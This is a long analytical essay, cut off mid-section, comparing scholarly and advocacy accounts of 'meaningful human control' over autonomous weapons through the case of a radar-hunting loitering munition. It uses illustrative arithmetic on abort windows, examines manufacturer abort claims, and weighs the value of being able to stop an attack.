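None of these conditions requires that anyone be able to stop an attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics, added that requirement in a 2014 statement, which called for a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

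The radar hunter clearly fails the ICRAC standard. It probably fails Article 36's too. The commander takes a positive step by launching and can answer for the result, but nobody knows before launch which object the munition will pick, so nobody can know why it picked that one.

The phrase "meaningful human control" still caught on. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that governments can understand it without technical knowledge, and that it is vague enough for states that disagree to keep talking. It also lets diplomats avoid arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. The UN expert group on these weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026), a critic of the stricter standards, thinks some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. Even so, 42 states backed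 it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

### What the person must know and be able to do

Horowitz and Scharre objected that ICRAC had described a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war. Since at least the invention of the catapult, armies have used weapons without a full, live picture of the target area and without being able to recall a projectile after launch. They argued that a standard that rules out even older weapons such as the sling can't be used to explain what is new about autonomy.

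Horowitz and Scharre based their own conditions for meaningful human control on how soldiers already use weapons. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft far out of sight, relying entirely on sensor data, and a computer then steers the missile. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles or rockets automatically under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre think people meaningfully control all of these weapons. They think someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks such control, even if each press fires a weapon, because that person knows nothing about what they are doing.

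Horowitz and Scharre require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure they act lawfully. They also require the weapon's makers to design and test it for effective control, and its operators to be properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre expressly reject a requirement that operators be able to abort or redirect a weapon after launch.

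The radar hunter can pass this test. The second condition is the difficult one, because what the commander knows at launch must justify a strike up to two hours later. Horowitz and Scharre say that limits on time and area can help maintain control, but they do not say how quickly information goes out of date. A commander whose scouts have just reported an empty valley could meet their standard. It is much less clear that the commander in the example could, because lorries are moving about and there is a village in the search area.

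Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff wrote a fuller account for UN delegates. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They go on to list four elements:

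- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- A person acts in good time, and there is a potential for timely intervention.
- Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

The third element is less demanding than it sounds. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". An automatic cut-off that ended a dive when a camera detected a crowd might therefore count. But Roff and Moyes also write that the key is that a person or persons can intervene, so it is unclear whether a machine's intervention would be enough.

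Roff and Moyes use a more restrictive unit of control, the individual attack. They require a commander close to the fighting to apply legal judgment to each attack, so a general order from headquarters is not enough, and the weapon may not start another attack unless a person orders it to. Without this rule, an army could call a week of strikes across a province a single "attack" and authorize them all with one decision. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not say how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last.

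A munition that destroys itself on the first radar it finds makes only one attack, so it stays within that limit, though a swarm that attacked every radar in the area might exceed it. Roff and Moyes add that a commander can predict less over a larger area or a longer time, and that she must activate the weapon while her information is still relevant. In the example, her information may be out of date within minutes and nobody can intervene, so the munition probably fails the standard.

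### Tracking and tracing

These accounts list what a person must know and do, but they don't explain why those things amount to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to do so in 2018. They built on the idea that people control an outcome if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Wood quotes the two conditions they drew from it:

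- **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- **Tracing.** What the system does must lead back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

Relevant reasons include plain facts, such as an object being a tank. The radar hunter tracks one reason to attack because it responds to a hostile radar signal. It does not track the reasons against attacking, and it will dive even if the lorry is parked beside a school. It can pass the tracing condition if the commander who launched it understood what it could and could not detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

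This conclusion could change if the drone were linked to an operator who could see the school and call off the attack. The drone and operator together would then respond to the school's presence as a reason to stop, which the drone alone does not do.

Wood rejects the tracking condition. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep his office at a temperature he finds comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a colleague who is coming to visit will fall ill in the cold. The thermostat has not tracked a moral reason, but Wood insists that it was under his meaningful control and that he simply forgot his colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but is grossly negligent. Wood adds that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, because the law applies to people.

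The thermostat example shows that control in the everyday sense does not require tracking. It is a weaker objection to a standard for weapons, because campaigners added the word "meaningful" to ask for more than everyday control. Wood is right that the law imposes duties on people, but those duties include cancelling an attack that proves unlawful. If the weapon cannot respond to the school, a person must be able to do so.

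### A standard that varies with the weapon, target and setting

Horowitz and Scharre complained that strict standards would exclude weapons that almost nobody objects to. Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of ICRAC, accept this complaint but think the mistake is to look for one level of control that suits every weapon and every use.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) derives three human roles from the main objections to autonomous weapons. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person can be held criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Human control has to fill all three roles, though how much control this takes depends on the case.

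Their earlier report on the subject, written for ICRAC, sets out five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks the target, and a person can override it and abort.
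5. A program selects and attacks the target with no further human involvement.

The default is level 1 or 2 human control. States may agree internationally on exceptions, which depend on what the weapon is for, where the army uses it and how it works. Level 3 can suffice if planners have already chosen known targets and an operator only confirms that nothing has changed. It may also suffice on the high seas or in a desert without civilians. Level 4 is acceptable for systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases, such as the Phalanx. Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons for more human control because they make the weapon harder to predict.

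The radar hunter works at level 5, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it. Adding a radio link with an abort button would only move it to level 4, which would still not be enough for a weapon that searches for targets near a village. There, a person would have to choose among the radars it found. In an empty desert, it might be enough for a person to approve the weapon's choice.

Their 2021 article discusses a version of this case. The Harpy NG, a newer model of the Harpy, can search for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. They use Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control to explain what goes wrong. On that definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if she gives it and doesn't occur if she doesn't. If the outcome is the destruction of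 a radar with no civilians near it, her order to launch brings this about only while the area still resembles the picture she had of it. The longer the munition flies, the less confident she should be that it does.

The graded standard gives sensible results for both the Phalanx and the radar hunter more easily than any of the uniform standards does. But where jamming cuts every link, a person can neither choose nor approve a target, so an army would have to give up hunting mobile radars with munitions of this kind. The standard would also be slow to adapt, because each exception would need international agreement.

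### Control through planning

At the other extreme, the Dutch government has defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack, by choosing the objective, weapon, area and time. The radar hunter meets this standard if commanders planned the attack carefully.

Control in the wider loop seems reasonable for a fixed radar on a known hill, because people have in effect chosen the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this, but they find the approach largely unhelpful when the weapon searches for targets that nobody has located yet, and "deeply problematic" where civilians are present. The state owes those civilians care throughout the attack, but its agents can influence events only before it starts. The ICRC, too, has objected that control in the wider loop does not capture what the law requires.

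Two papers would keep much of the wider loop but replace "control" with "command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the problem that a person cannot follow a weapon that reacts in milliseconds or stay attentive to one that does nothing for hours. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before a mission, when officers have time to think and experts to consult, they could similarly draw up an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions.

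They would prepare for this with simulations that run at a speed people can follow. For the radar hunter, officers might watch many two-hour searches sped up, note when the munition behaved badly, and write the limits accordingly. Devitt proposes only a method and leaves the legal and ethical limits to whoever writes each directive, so whether the munition passes depends on the directive.

The comparison with a patient's advance directive offers limited reassurance. A doctor interprets the directive in light of what has happened since it was written, but nobody does this for the instructions given to a munition without a communications link. The directive also concerns the patient's own body, whereas the villagers have not consented to the risk the munition poses to them.

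*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its model of human control on "mission command", which most Western forces say they practise. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the risk she accepts, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat machines similarly, although they accept that the mutual trust between commander and subordinate does not carry over to a machine. They argue that direct control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt.

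They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, because that serves the commander's purpose, and she approves when the request finally arrives.

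Most people would want an ambulance to behave like this, but the same freedom would be alarming in the radar hunter. If the munition found no radar in its 10 square kilometres and lost contact, it might search the next valley to complete its mission. Hepworth and colleagues insist that designers build legal and ethical constraints into the machine's choices, and an army could make the boundary of the search area absolute. The munition would then pass because of that fixed limit, and its freedom to interpret orders would have contributed nothing.

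### Wood's defence of weapons outside the loop

Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, gives the most careful defence of the idea that people can exercise control entirely in advance. In an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that is completely beyond their reach once launched.

He first argues that some versions of the requirement amount to bans. If a person must directly control every individual attack, no weapon with nobody in or on the loop can qualify, however safe it is. Systems that have shot down incoming missiles for decades would also fail. So might ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads, because the people who fire them cannot foresee exactly what each warhead will encounter. Wood takes this as proof that meaningful control does not require a person to take part at the moment of attack.

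In Wood's view, it depends instead on the "policy loop", a term he borrows from Sean Welsh for the setting of the rules that a weapon follows. He thinks a person need not be in the "firing loop", where those rules are carried out. People in the policy loop can greatly limit what the weapon might do. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Its users can also restrict it to a certain place and time, require several sensors to agree before it fires, raise the level of confidence it needs, and load a list of markings it must never strike.

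Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A responsible commander makes up for this weakness without watching the weapon, by keeping it away from building sites and farmland or by sending it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are not working.

Wood also argues that machines decide nothing and only turn inputs into outputs. If a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and launches a weapon that can do it, every strike on such a vehicle follows from the combatant's will. Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system. If it hits a bulldozer by mistake, the combatant knowingly accepted that risk, as does a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing and where civilians might be hiding.

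He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, especially AI programs that recommend targets to analysts. A person approves every strike, but if that person trusts the program more than their own judgment, they may just be passing on its recommendations. On this account, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon after careful planning can have more control than an analyst who approves one recommendation after another.

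Wood requires that the user understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do. He assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He says his argument gives no positive reason to use autonomous weapons. He argues only that a lack of control is not what would make their use wrong.

The charge of a disguised ban holds against Article 36's wording and the similar demands of Human Rights Watch, but not against the graded standard, which permits missile defence without permitting everything else. It is also not obvious that the early campaigners meant anything as strict as that wording, since Wood himself quotes Roff as writing in 2024 that meaningful human control was never about direct physical control of weapons.

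He also seems to apply his threshold for control inconsistently. He writes that a weapon is under meaningful control if its user can reasonably foresee the outcomes, yet he says the same of someone firing blindly into the air, who cannot foresee where the bullets will land. If that shooter has meaningful control, then such control protects nobody, and any protection has to come from the laws of war. If the shooter lacks it, control depends on foresight, and the standard must address how long a commander's foresight lasts.

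The comparison with a grenade fails here because the soldier who throws one acts on what he saw seconds earlier, while the radar hunter may strike two hours after its commander last had any influence on it. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with the distance in time and space between launch and impact, but precautions at launch can only deal with what somebody foresaw. A no-strike list that includes the village school won't protect refugees who stop for the night beside a radar lorry. Wood's comparison with an anti-tank mine is better, since a mine also waits for its target, but unlike the radar hunter it stays where soldiers put it.

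The idea of extending one's will has a similar weakness. The commander wanted to destroy enemy radars in general, but she didn't want to destroy this radar beside these refugees and might well have refused if asked. Wood can fairly reply that she is responsible for taking the risk. That largely meets Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand for accountability and partly meets their demand for moral agency, but it leaves nobody to act as the fail-safe.

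Wood's discussion of offloading is the most valuable part of the article because it undermines the assumption that a person in the loop is always in control. But he goes too far in calling the contrast a difference in kind. A lazy commander can launch the radar hunter with the manufacturer's default settings and think no harder than the analyst who clicks "approve". A diligent analyst can also check every recommendation, and Wood concedes that not all recommendation programs lead people to offload their will. Whether people extend or offload their will seems to depend at least as much on how they use the machine as on which machine they use.

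His argument is strongest for a short search of empty ground, where little can change in ways the commander did not foresee. In a two-hour search of farmland that includes a village, careful planning better supports the claim that she is responsible than the claim that she is in control.

### Verdicts on the radar hunter

The accounts give these results for the munition that nobody can contact after launch. Some are inferences, since most of the authors did not discuss such a case.

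| Account | Is the munition under sufficient human control? | Must a person be able to stop the attack after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Probably not: nobody knows which object it will choose | Not stated |
| ICRAC (2014) | No | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the commander's information is good enough for the whole two hours | No |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably not: information ages and nobody can intervene | Yes, though an automatic system might do it |
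| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No: it passes tracing but fails tracking | Not stated, but it would help with tracking |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | A person must at least be able to withhold approval of the strike |
| Wider loop | Yes, after careful planning | No |
| Devitt | Depends on the directive | No |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, within firm limits | No |
| Wood | Yes, if the commander understands the weapon and restricts it suitably | No |

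The accounts that accept the munition are the ones that do not require a way to stop it. The stricter accounts, which do require one, have more support than the table suggests. Drawing on two earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues list four features common to existing definitions of meaningful human control, including the means and the time to intervene effectively.

For a loitering munition, "after launch" covers both the search and the much shorter dive. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default requires a person to choose the target once the munition has found it, so the operator can prevent a strike during the search by not choosing a target. They do not say that the operator must still be able to call off the dive. ICRAC's demand for a means to abort the attack also covers the dive, when a lorry full of children might pull up beside the radar after the operator has approved the strike.

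## Finding the last moment at which an attack can be stopped

If a lorry full of children pulls up beside the radar during the dive, the operator has a few seconds at most to call off the strike. The exact time depends on the drone's speed, the radio link and the operator's reactions, and can be estimated with simple arithmetic. Without such an estimate, nobody can check an army's claim that a person could have intervened.

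### What "reversible" can mean

Reversing an attack, in the plainest sense, means undoing its harm. This is impossible once somebody has died, whether a soldier or a machine fired.

People also call harm reversible if someone can repair it or compensate for it. An army can rebuild a bridge, treat a wounded farmer or pay for his burnt field. Whether it does so depends on money and politics after the attack and has little to do with whether the weapon was a drone or a shell.

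Shot reversibility means that a person can stop or divert an attack before it harms anyone. This can be a property of a weapon, because it depends on whether the weapon can receive an order, how fast it flies and how sharply it can turn. The name is slightly misleading, since stopping an attack in time prevents harm rather than reversing it. It is a separate question how much this ability matters morally, given that death is final.

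### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The law already assumes that some attacks can be stopped. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

This duty can bind only people who are still able to stop the attack. A gunner whose shell is already in the air does not break the rule by failing to call it back, and the article does not oblige armies to use weapons they can stop after launch. But Article 57(2)(a) requires them to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. If two weapons would do the same job and civilians might wander into the area, that requirement is a reason to choose the one an operator can still divert after launch.

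Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a child who walks into a targeted building while the projectile is on its way. For most of the history of long-range weapons, nobody could prevent such a death after launch, and people have accepted it as "a terrible but not immoral consequence" because those who fired had done their best with what they knew. An operator who watches the child on a screen and has a working abort button cannot offer the same excuse, so the button increases the operator's responsibility as well as the child's safety.

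The same problem arises when a combatant surrenders. Suppose a drone is diving at a soldier in a trench, and he drops his rifle and raises his hands when it is 400 metres away. He was a lawful target when the operator approved the attack, but he no longer is. Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*. That includes a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An operator who can still turn the drone away must do so.

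Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, point out that the protection therefore holds even when the attacker fails to notice their status. Article 57(2)(b) is weaker here because the duty to cancel begins only when the problem "becomes apparent", and an army whose drone sends back no pictures is unlikely to notice one. It would be perverse if an army could escape the duty by choosing not to look. The wording of Article 41 partly prevents this, though the army could still argue that nobody could have recognised a surrender through a drone without a camera.

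The verbs "cancel" and "suspend" also suggest different designs. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), which is about AI systems in general, contrasts an emergency stop with a button that interrupts an automatic process for a set time. After an emergency stop, somebody has to restart the system. This can be slow and expensive, so people tend to avoid using the emergency stop and let the process run. After an interruption, the person or the system can resume the process at once.

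The same temptation probably exists with drones. If a munition has to crash whenever its operator aborts, the army loses a weapon with each false alarm. An operator whose drone can climb away, circle and attack again loses only a little time by acting on a doubt. Operators are therefore likely to abort more often if they can suspend an attack than if they can only cancel it, even if both are possible equally late in the dive.

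### Working out the abort window

The abort window runs from the start of the attack to the last moment at which someone can stop it. To find out whether it is long enough for a particular attack, an investigator or a planner can proceed as follows:

1. Mark four moments: launch, target lock (when the drone fixes on one object), the last moment at which an abort order still works, and impact.
2. List the changes between launch and impact that would make the attack unlawful or pointless.
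3. For each change, add up the time people need to notice it, understand it and decide what to do, the time the order takes to reach the drone, and the time the drone takes to turn away.
4. Compare this total with the time left before impact when the change occurs.

A drone that locks on to a target 500 metres away and flies straight at it arrives after 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, or after about 8 seconds at 60 metres a second (216 kilometres an hour). The operator might need 2 seconds to notice a change, 3 to understand it and 2 to decide. The order might then take half a second to reach the drone, which might need another second and a half to veer off. All these figures are illustrative, and real ones would vary with the drone, the operator and the scene.

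| | Drone at 100 km/h | Drone at 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from lock to impact | 18 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| Time to transmit and execute the order | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Abort window, counted from lock | 16 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Time to notice, understand and decide | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time to spare if the change occurs at lock | 9 seconds | None: 0.7 seconds too late |
| Distance at which it becomes too late to react to a change | 250 metres | 540 metres |

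The distance in the bottom row is the drone's speed multiplied by the full response time of 9 seconds. A soldier who surrenders when the drone is 400 metres away survives if the drone is the slower one and dies if it is the faster one. The abort button on both drones works until 2 seconds before impact. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise control until the last 2 seconds, although with these figures nobody can stop the attack in response to something that happens in the last 9 seconds.

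If the radio link fails, the operator immediately loses the ability to stop the attack, even if the slower drone still has 18 seconds to fly. The operator may not know that the link has failed, since a frozen picture can look like a scene in which nothing is moving.

The length of the window also depends on which moment counts as the start of the attack. If a munition searches for two hours and dives for ten seconds, the window is about two hours counted from launch, but less than ten seconds counted from lock. The longer window is relevant to a ceasefire announced during the search, but if a lorry arrives during the dive, only the shorter one is relevant.

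### What takes the time

The operator can see some changes in the drone's picture, such as a person with raised hands or a bus coming round a corner. The operator learns of others only through a message, such as one saying that friendly troops have entered the building or that another weapon has already destroyed the target. News of these changes takes longer to reach the operator because someone else must first notice the change and work out which drone it affects.

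Umbrello and Wood's account of *hors de combat* status would add to the changes that no camera can show. They argue that soldiers who can do nothing to affect the fighting are out of combat even if they are armed and have not surrendered. One of their examples is a train carrying tanks to the front, stranded at a deep river because every bridge strong enough is down. They acknowledge that this reading is wider than usual. If it is right, the people on the train could gain protection in the middle of an attack because a bridge fell many kilometres away.

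Even a visible change can be hard to understand in time. A man may raise his hands to surrender or to shield his face, and one who runs from a diving drone may be surrendering, fleeing or going to fetch a weapon. The operator sees the target more clearly as the drone gets closer, but has less time left to act.

Planners can shorten the decision by agreeing beforehand when to abort. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) discusses a weapon that chooses its own specific target, leaving a person with a right of veto but very little time to use it. The paper considers when the person can exercise that right in practice, and concludes that there must be guidelines on when to override the weapon. A rule such as "abort if any unidentified person enters the picture" is quick to apply, whereas an operator who has to weigh a possible civilian's life against a radar's military value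 will need more than the 2 seconds in the example.

An order to abort also takes time to reach the drone. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes that a command centre abort a mission by sending the drone a coded message over a satellite channel, which the drone confirms over a different channel, such as another satellite. This protects against fake or lost orders and should work well when the drone is still an hour from its target, but over the last 500 metres every relay and check uses up time that the operator needs. The paper's example is a night strike on an isolated building, where it considers civilians very unlikely to be close by.

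An army can gain more time to stop an attack by making the drone approach more slowly or by requiring a final look from further away. But a slower drone is easier to shoot down, and the crew sees less from further away. Some targets also leave so little time that a crew that waits to be sure may lose them. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes an executive of Israel Aerospace Industries who said that the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, was designed for "fast-moving targets that 'blink' for a few seconds at a time".

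### Bullets, shells, bombs and mines

Drones are easier to judge next to older weapons. The times below are rough and vary with range and height.

| Weapon | Time between firing or laying and harm | Can a person still stop or divert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Less than half a second at 300 metres | No |
| Ordinary artillery shell | Half a minute or more at long range | No |
| Laser-guided bomb | About half a minute from a high-flying aircraft | Yes, by moving the laser spot, until the bomb is too low to turn |
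| Loitering munition with a working link | Minutes or hours of searching, then a dive of seconds | Yes during the search, and during the dive if the design allows it |
| Loitering munition without a link | The same | No, though it may abort by itself |
| Landmine | Days to decades, then an instant | Only by removing or disabling it before someone sets it off |

A shell may be in the air for as long as a laser-guided bomb, but its crew can't stop or redirect it. The bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that someone keeps on the target. If a bus appears, that person can move the spot to an empty field and the bomb will follow it. The bomb still explodes, though, and in a dense city there may be nowhere harmless to send it. Cloud or smoke can also hide the spot from the bomb. A drone that can climb away is safer in this respect because it doesn't have to explode anywhere.

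Landmines show that having a long time to stop an attack isn't enough. Engineers may have years to clear a mine, but somebody has to know where it is. Nobody is watching when a child walks towards it, and once she steps on it, it's too late to stop the explosion.

On these comparisons, a loitering munition with a good link is among the easiest weapons to stop, and far easier than the artillery shells that armies routinely use. It would be odd to condemn the drone for having an abort window of only 16 seconds while accepting shells that have none. But a drone that selects its own target may pick one that nobody has looked at, whereas a gunner normally chooses where a shell will land. The drone's operator therefore needs the window to check the target for the first time, as well as to respond to late changes.

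### What manufacturers claim about "abort" functions

Many manufacturers say that operators can "abort" or "wave off" an attack by their loitering munitions. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) collects public information on 24 models from 10 countries. The sample includes models from established Israeli and American manufacturers, models from newer manufacturers in countries such as Turkey and Poland, and models that had been used in combat. Manufacturers or other sources say that most of the 24 have an abort function, though Bode and Watts do not give the exact number.

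They describe the abort function as a way to call off a strike if conditions change between the detection of a possible target and the authorisation of the strike, for instance because a non-combatant has entered the area. But if the weapon needs an operator's approval, the operator can already prevent the strike during that period by withholding approval. This kind of abort function therefore adds little to having a person in the loop, and it doesn't establish that anyone can stop the dive.

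Israel Aerospace Industries states that the Harop, a relative of the Harpy with a camera and a two-way data link, dives on a target that its operator has picked from the video. The company adds that the operator can abort the attack and attack again with the same munition, which would make it a case of suspension. Bode and Watts accordingly list this wave-off as a further point of control after the operator's approval. Watts and Bode's catalogue records that the company promises "control up to the last moment" for the Mini Harpy in its human-in-the-loop mode. That phrase does not specify a number of seconds. The Mini Harpy can also attack radars autonomously.

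The original Harpy has a different kind of abort function. It breaks off its dive and goes back to circling if the radar it is attacking switches off. The Chien Hsiang, a similar Taiwanese munition, reportedly does the same. The loss of the signal triggers the abort, without a human decision and regardless of what is happening on the ground. A radar crew that surrendered would probably be safe for the moment only if it also switched off its radar, and a school next to a working radar would also be in danger.

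These findings have major limitations. Bode and Watts worked from brochures, press releases, news reports and social media, and they warn that manufacturers may exaggerate their weapons' autonomy when selling them and play it down before the United Nations. They also did not know the rules of engagement armies follow when using these weapons, so a function may exist without anyone being allowed or trained to use it. They describe the catalogue's entries as "indicative rather than definite" and say they have neither used the weapons nor observed them in testing. They left out Iranian models such as the Shahed 136, partly for lack of data, and their survey ends in early 2023.

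The survey is therefore good evidence that manufacturers think buyers want an abort function, or at least want to be able to say they have one, but it is weak evidence that operators can stop a real attack in its last seconds. To settle that, an army would have to publish trial results showing how close to the target its operators could still turn the drone away, and how often jamming prevented them.

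### When the link fails

In a summary of their study for the ICRC, Bode and Watts explain that operators typically supervise these weapons through a two-way data link. An operator can't abort an attack without that link, so the designer must decide in advance what the drone will do if it fails during an attack.

A drone that loses contact with its operator could continue towards its target, or it could abort the attack automatically. With automatic self-abort, the drone breaks off the attack if its operator's regular signal doesn't arrive for a set time. It may then climb and circle until the link returns, fly to a place where its users can recover it, or crash in an area they chose beforehand. Users can already program the Harpy NG to ditch in a designated area if it fails to find its target.

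A drone that aborts its own attack when it loses its radio link also has a last moment at which it can do so. Radio links often drop out briefly, so a drone that aborted after a tenth of a second without a signal would rarely finish an attack. Suppose it waits 2 seconds before treating the link as lost and then takes 1.5 seconds to veer off. In that time it covers 210 metres at 60 metres a second, or about 97 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. If the link fails closer to the target than that, the drone will still hit it. These figures are also illustrative, but any self-abort rule leaves some final distance within which it cannot prevent the strike.

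Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies its target by its own image recognition, through a human operator and from separate intelligence. If its communications fail, only its own recognition is left. She writes that this may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. The argument is strongest when the operator hasn't yet confirmed the target. If the operator confirmed a tank on an empty road 3 seconds before the link failed, the drone has lost very little information.

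She also asks whether a weapon that aborts by itself is still under meaningful human control. A weapon that aborts when it loses communications is following a human instruction not to attack unless people can stop it. That instruction is easier to defend than one to carry on regardless, because people can usually try again after a mistaken abort. Devitt's other example, a weapon that moves its point of impact from one corner of a building to another to reduce the harm, is a harder case because the weapon makes a new choice about who will be in danger.

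Self-abort is a serious military disadvantage, because any enemy with a jammer could turn the drone away. Jamming tends to be worst near valuable targets, so self-abort would protect those targets best. Bode and Watts report that Wahid Nawabi, the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has promoted greater autonomy as a way to make the company's munitions less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures. Self-abort would give up much of that advantage. *Stepping back from the brink*, a 2021 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, gives the military value of autonomy as one reason it is so difficult to regulate.

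Aborting a strike may also harm people on the attacker's own side. If the drone was diving at a gun that was shelling a village or a patrol, the gun keeps firing. A drone that ditches may leave a live warhead in a field, where a farmer could find it.

An army could vary its rules with the circumstances. It could require self-abort near homes and roads but let the drone continue against a warship far out at sea. It could also let the drone finish an attack if an operator had confirmed the target and its surroundings within the last few seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded standard supports this approach, since it requires more control where civilians are likely to be present. Under that standard, the radar hunter over farmland would break off whenever the link failed, and the army would have to accept that enemy jammers would save some radars.

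## Whether the power to stop an attack makes human control meaningful

An army that breaks off its attacks whenever the radio link fails will lose some targets, so it needs a good reason for this policy. One reason is that the policy lets people prevent some mistakes. A more ambitious claim is that people have meaningful control over a weapon if and only if they can stop its attack.

### Why it matters that death is final

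In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible act calls for more caution than a reversible one. They considered planners deciding whether to build on wild land. If the planners leave the land alone this year, they can still build next year, when they may know more about what the wilderness is worth. If they build now, they can't use anything they learn later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an irreversible project has to promise more than an ordinary surplus of benefits over costs, because it removes the option of deciding later with better information.

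Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with a single best estimate choose the irreversible act too often. Both results hold even if planners are not averse to risk. But the option to wait has no value if no new information will arrive or if nobody could act on it. Even when it has value, planners still have to weigh it against what they would lose by delaying.

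In 1982, Admiral Sandy Woodward commanded the British task force in the Falklands War. According to Defence in Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019), an aircraft with an apparently hostile profile approached his ships on an intercept course. His rules of engagement and the law both allowed him to shoot it down, but he held his fire, and the aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. If it had been hostile, he might have lost a ship by waiting. Firing a missile with an abort function would have been a poor substitute for holding fire, because someone would have had to recognise the airliner during the missile's short flight.

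Opponents of the death penalty make a similar argument about irrevocable error. Courts sometimes convict innocent people. If new evidence clears a prisoner, the state can release and compensate them, but it can do nothing for someone it has executed. Opponents conclude that a state whose courts make mistakes should not impose a punishment it cannot reverse.

Defenders of the death penalty can reply that prison is irrevocable too, since nobody can give a person back 20 lost years and some innocent prisoners die before anyone discovers the mistake. The years already served are lost, but the state can still end the sentence early. Similarly, when a drone is in flight, the attack has begun but someone may still be able to prevent the worst of the harm.

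The comparison with capital punishment fails because delay is more dangerous in war. A prisoner under guard threatens few people, so the state can put off an execution for decades with little risk. If an army decides not to attack a gun crew, the crew may kill someone in the next minute, and that death is also irreversible. In war, irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about killing, but it can also be a reason to act before the enemy does.

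An abort button is more like a last-minute stay of execution than a prison sentence. If an official can telephone the execution chamber, new evidence may still save the prisoner in the final hour. Nobody thinks this allows a court to convict on weaker evidence, but an army with a good abort button might be tempted to launch attacks on weaker evidence because it can still stop them.

### Comparing a strike, a delay and an attack that someone can stop

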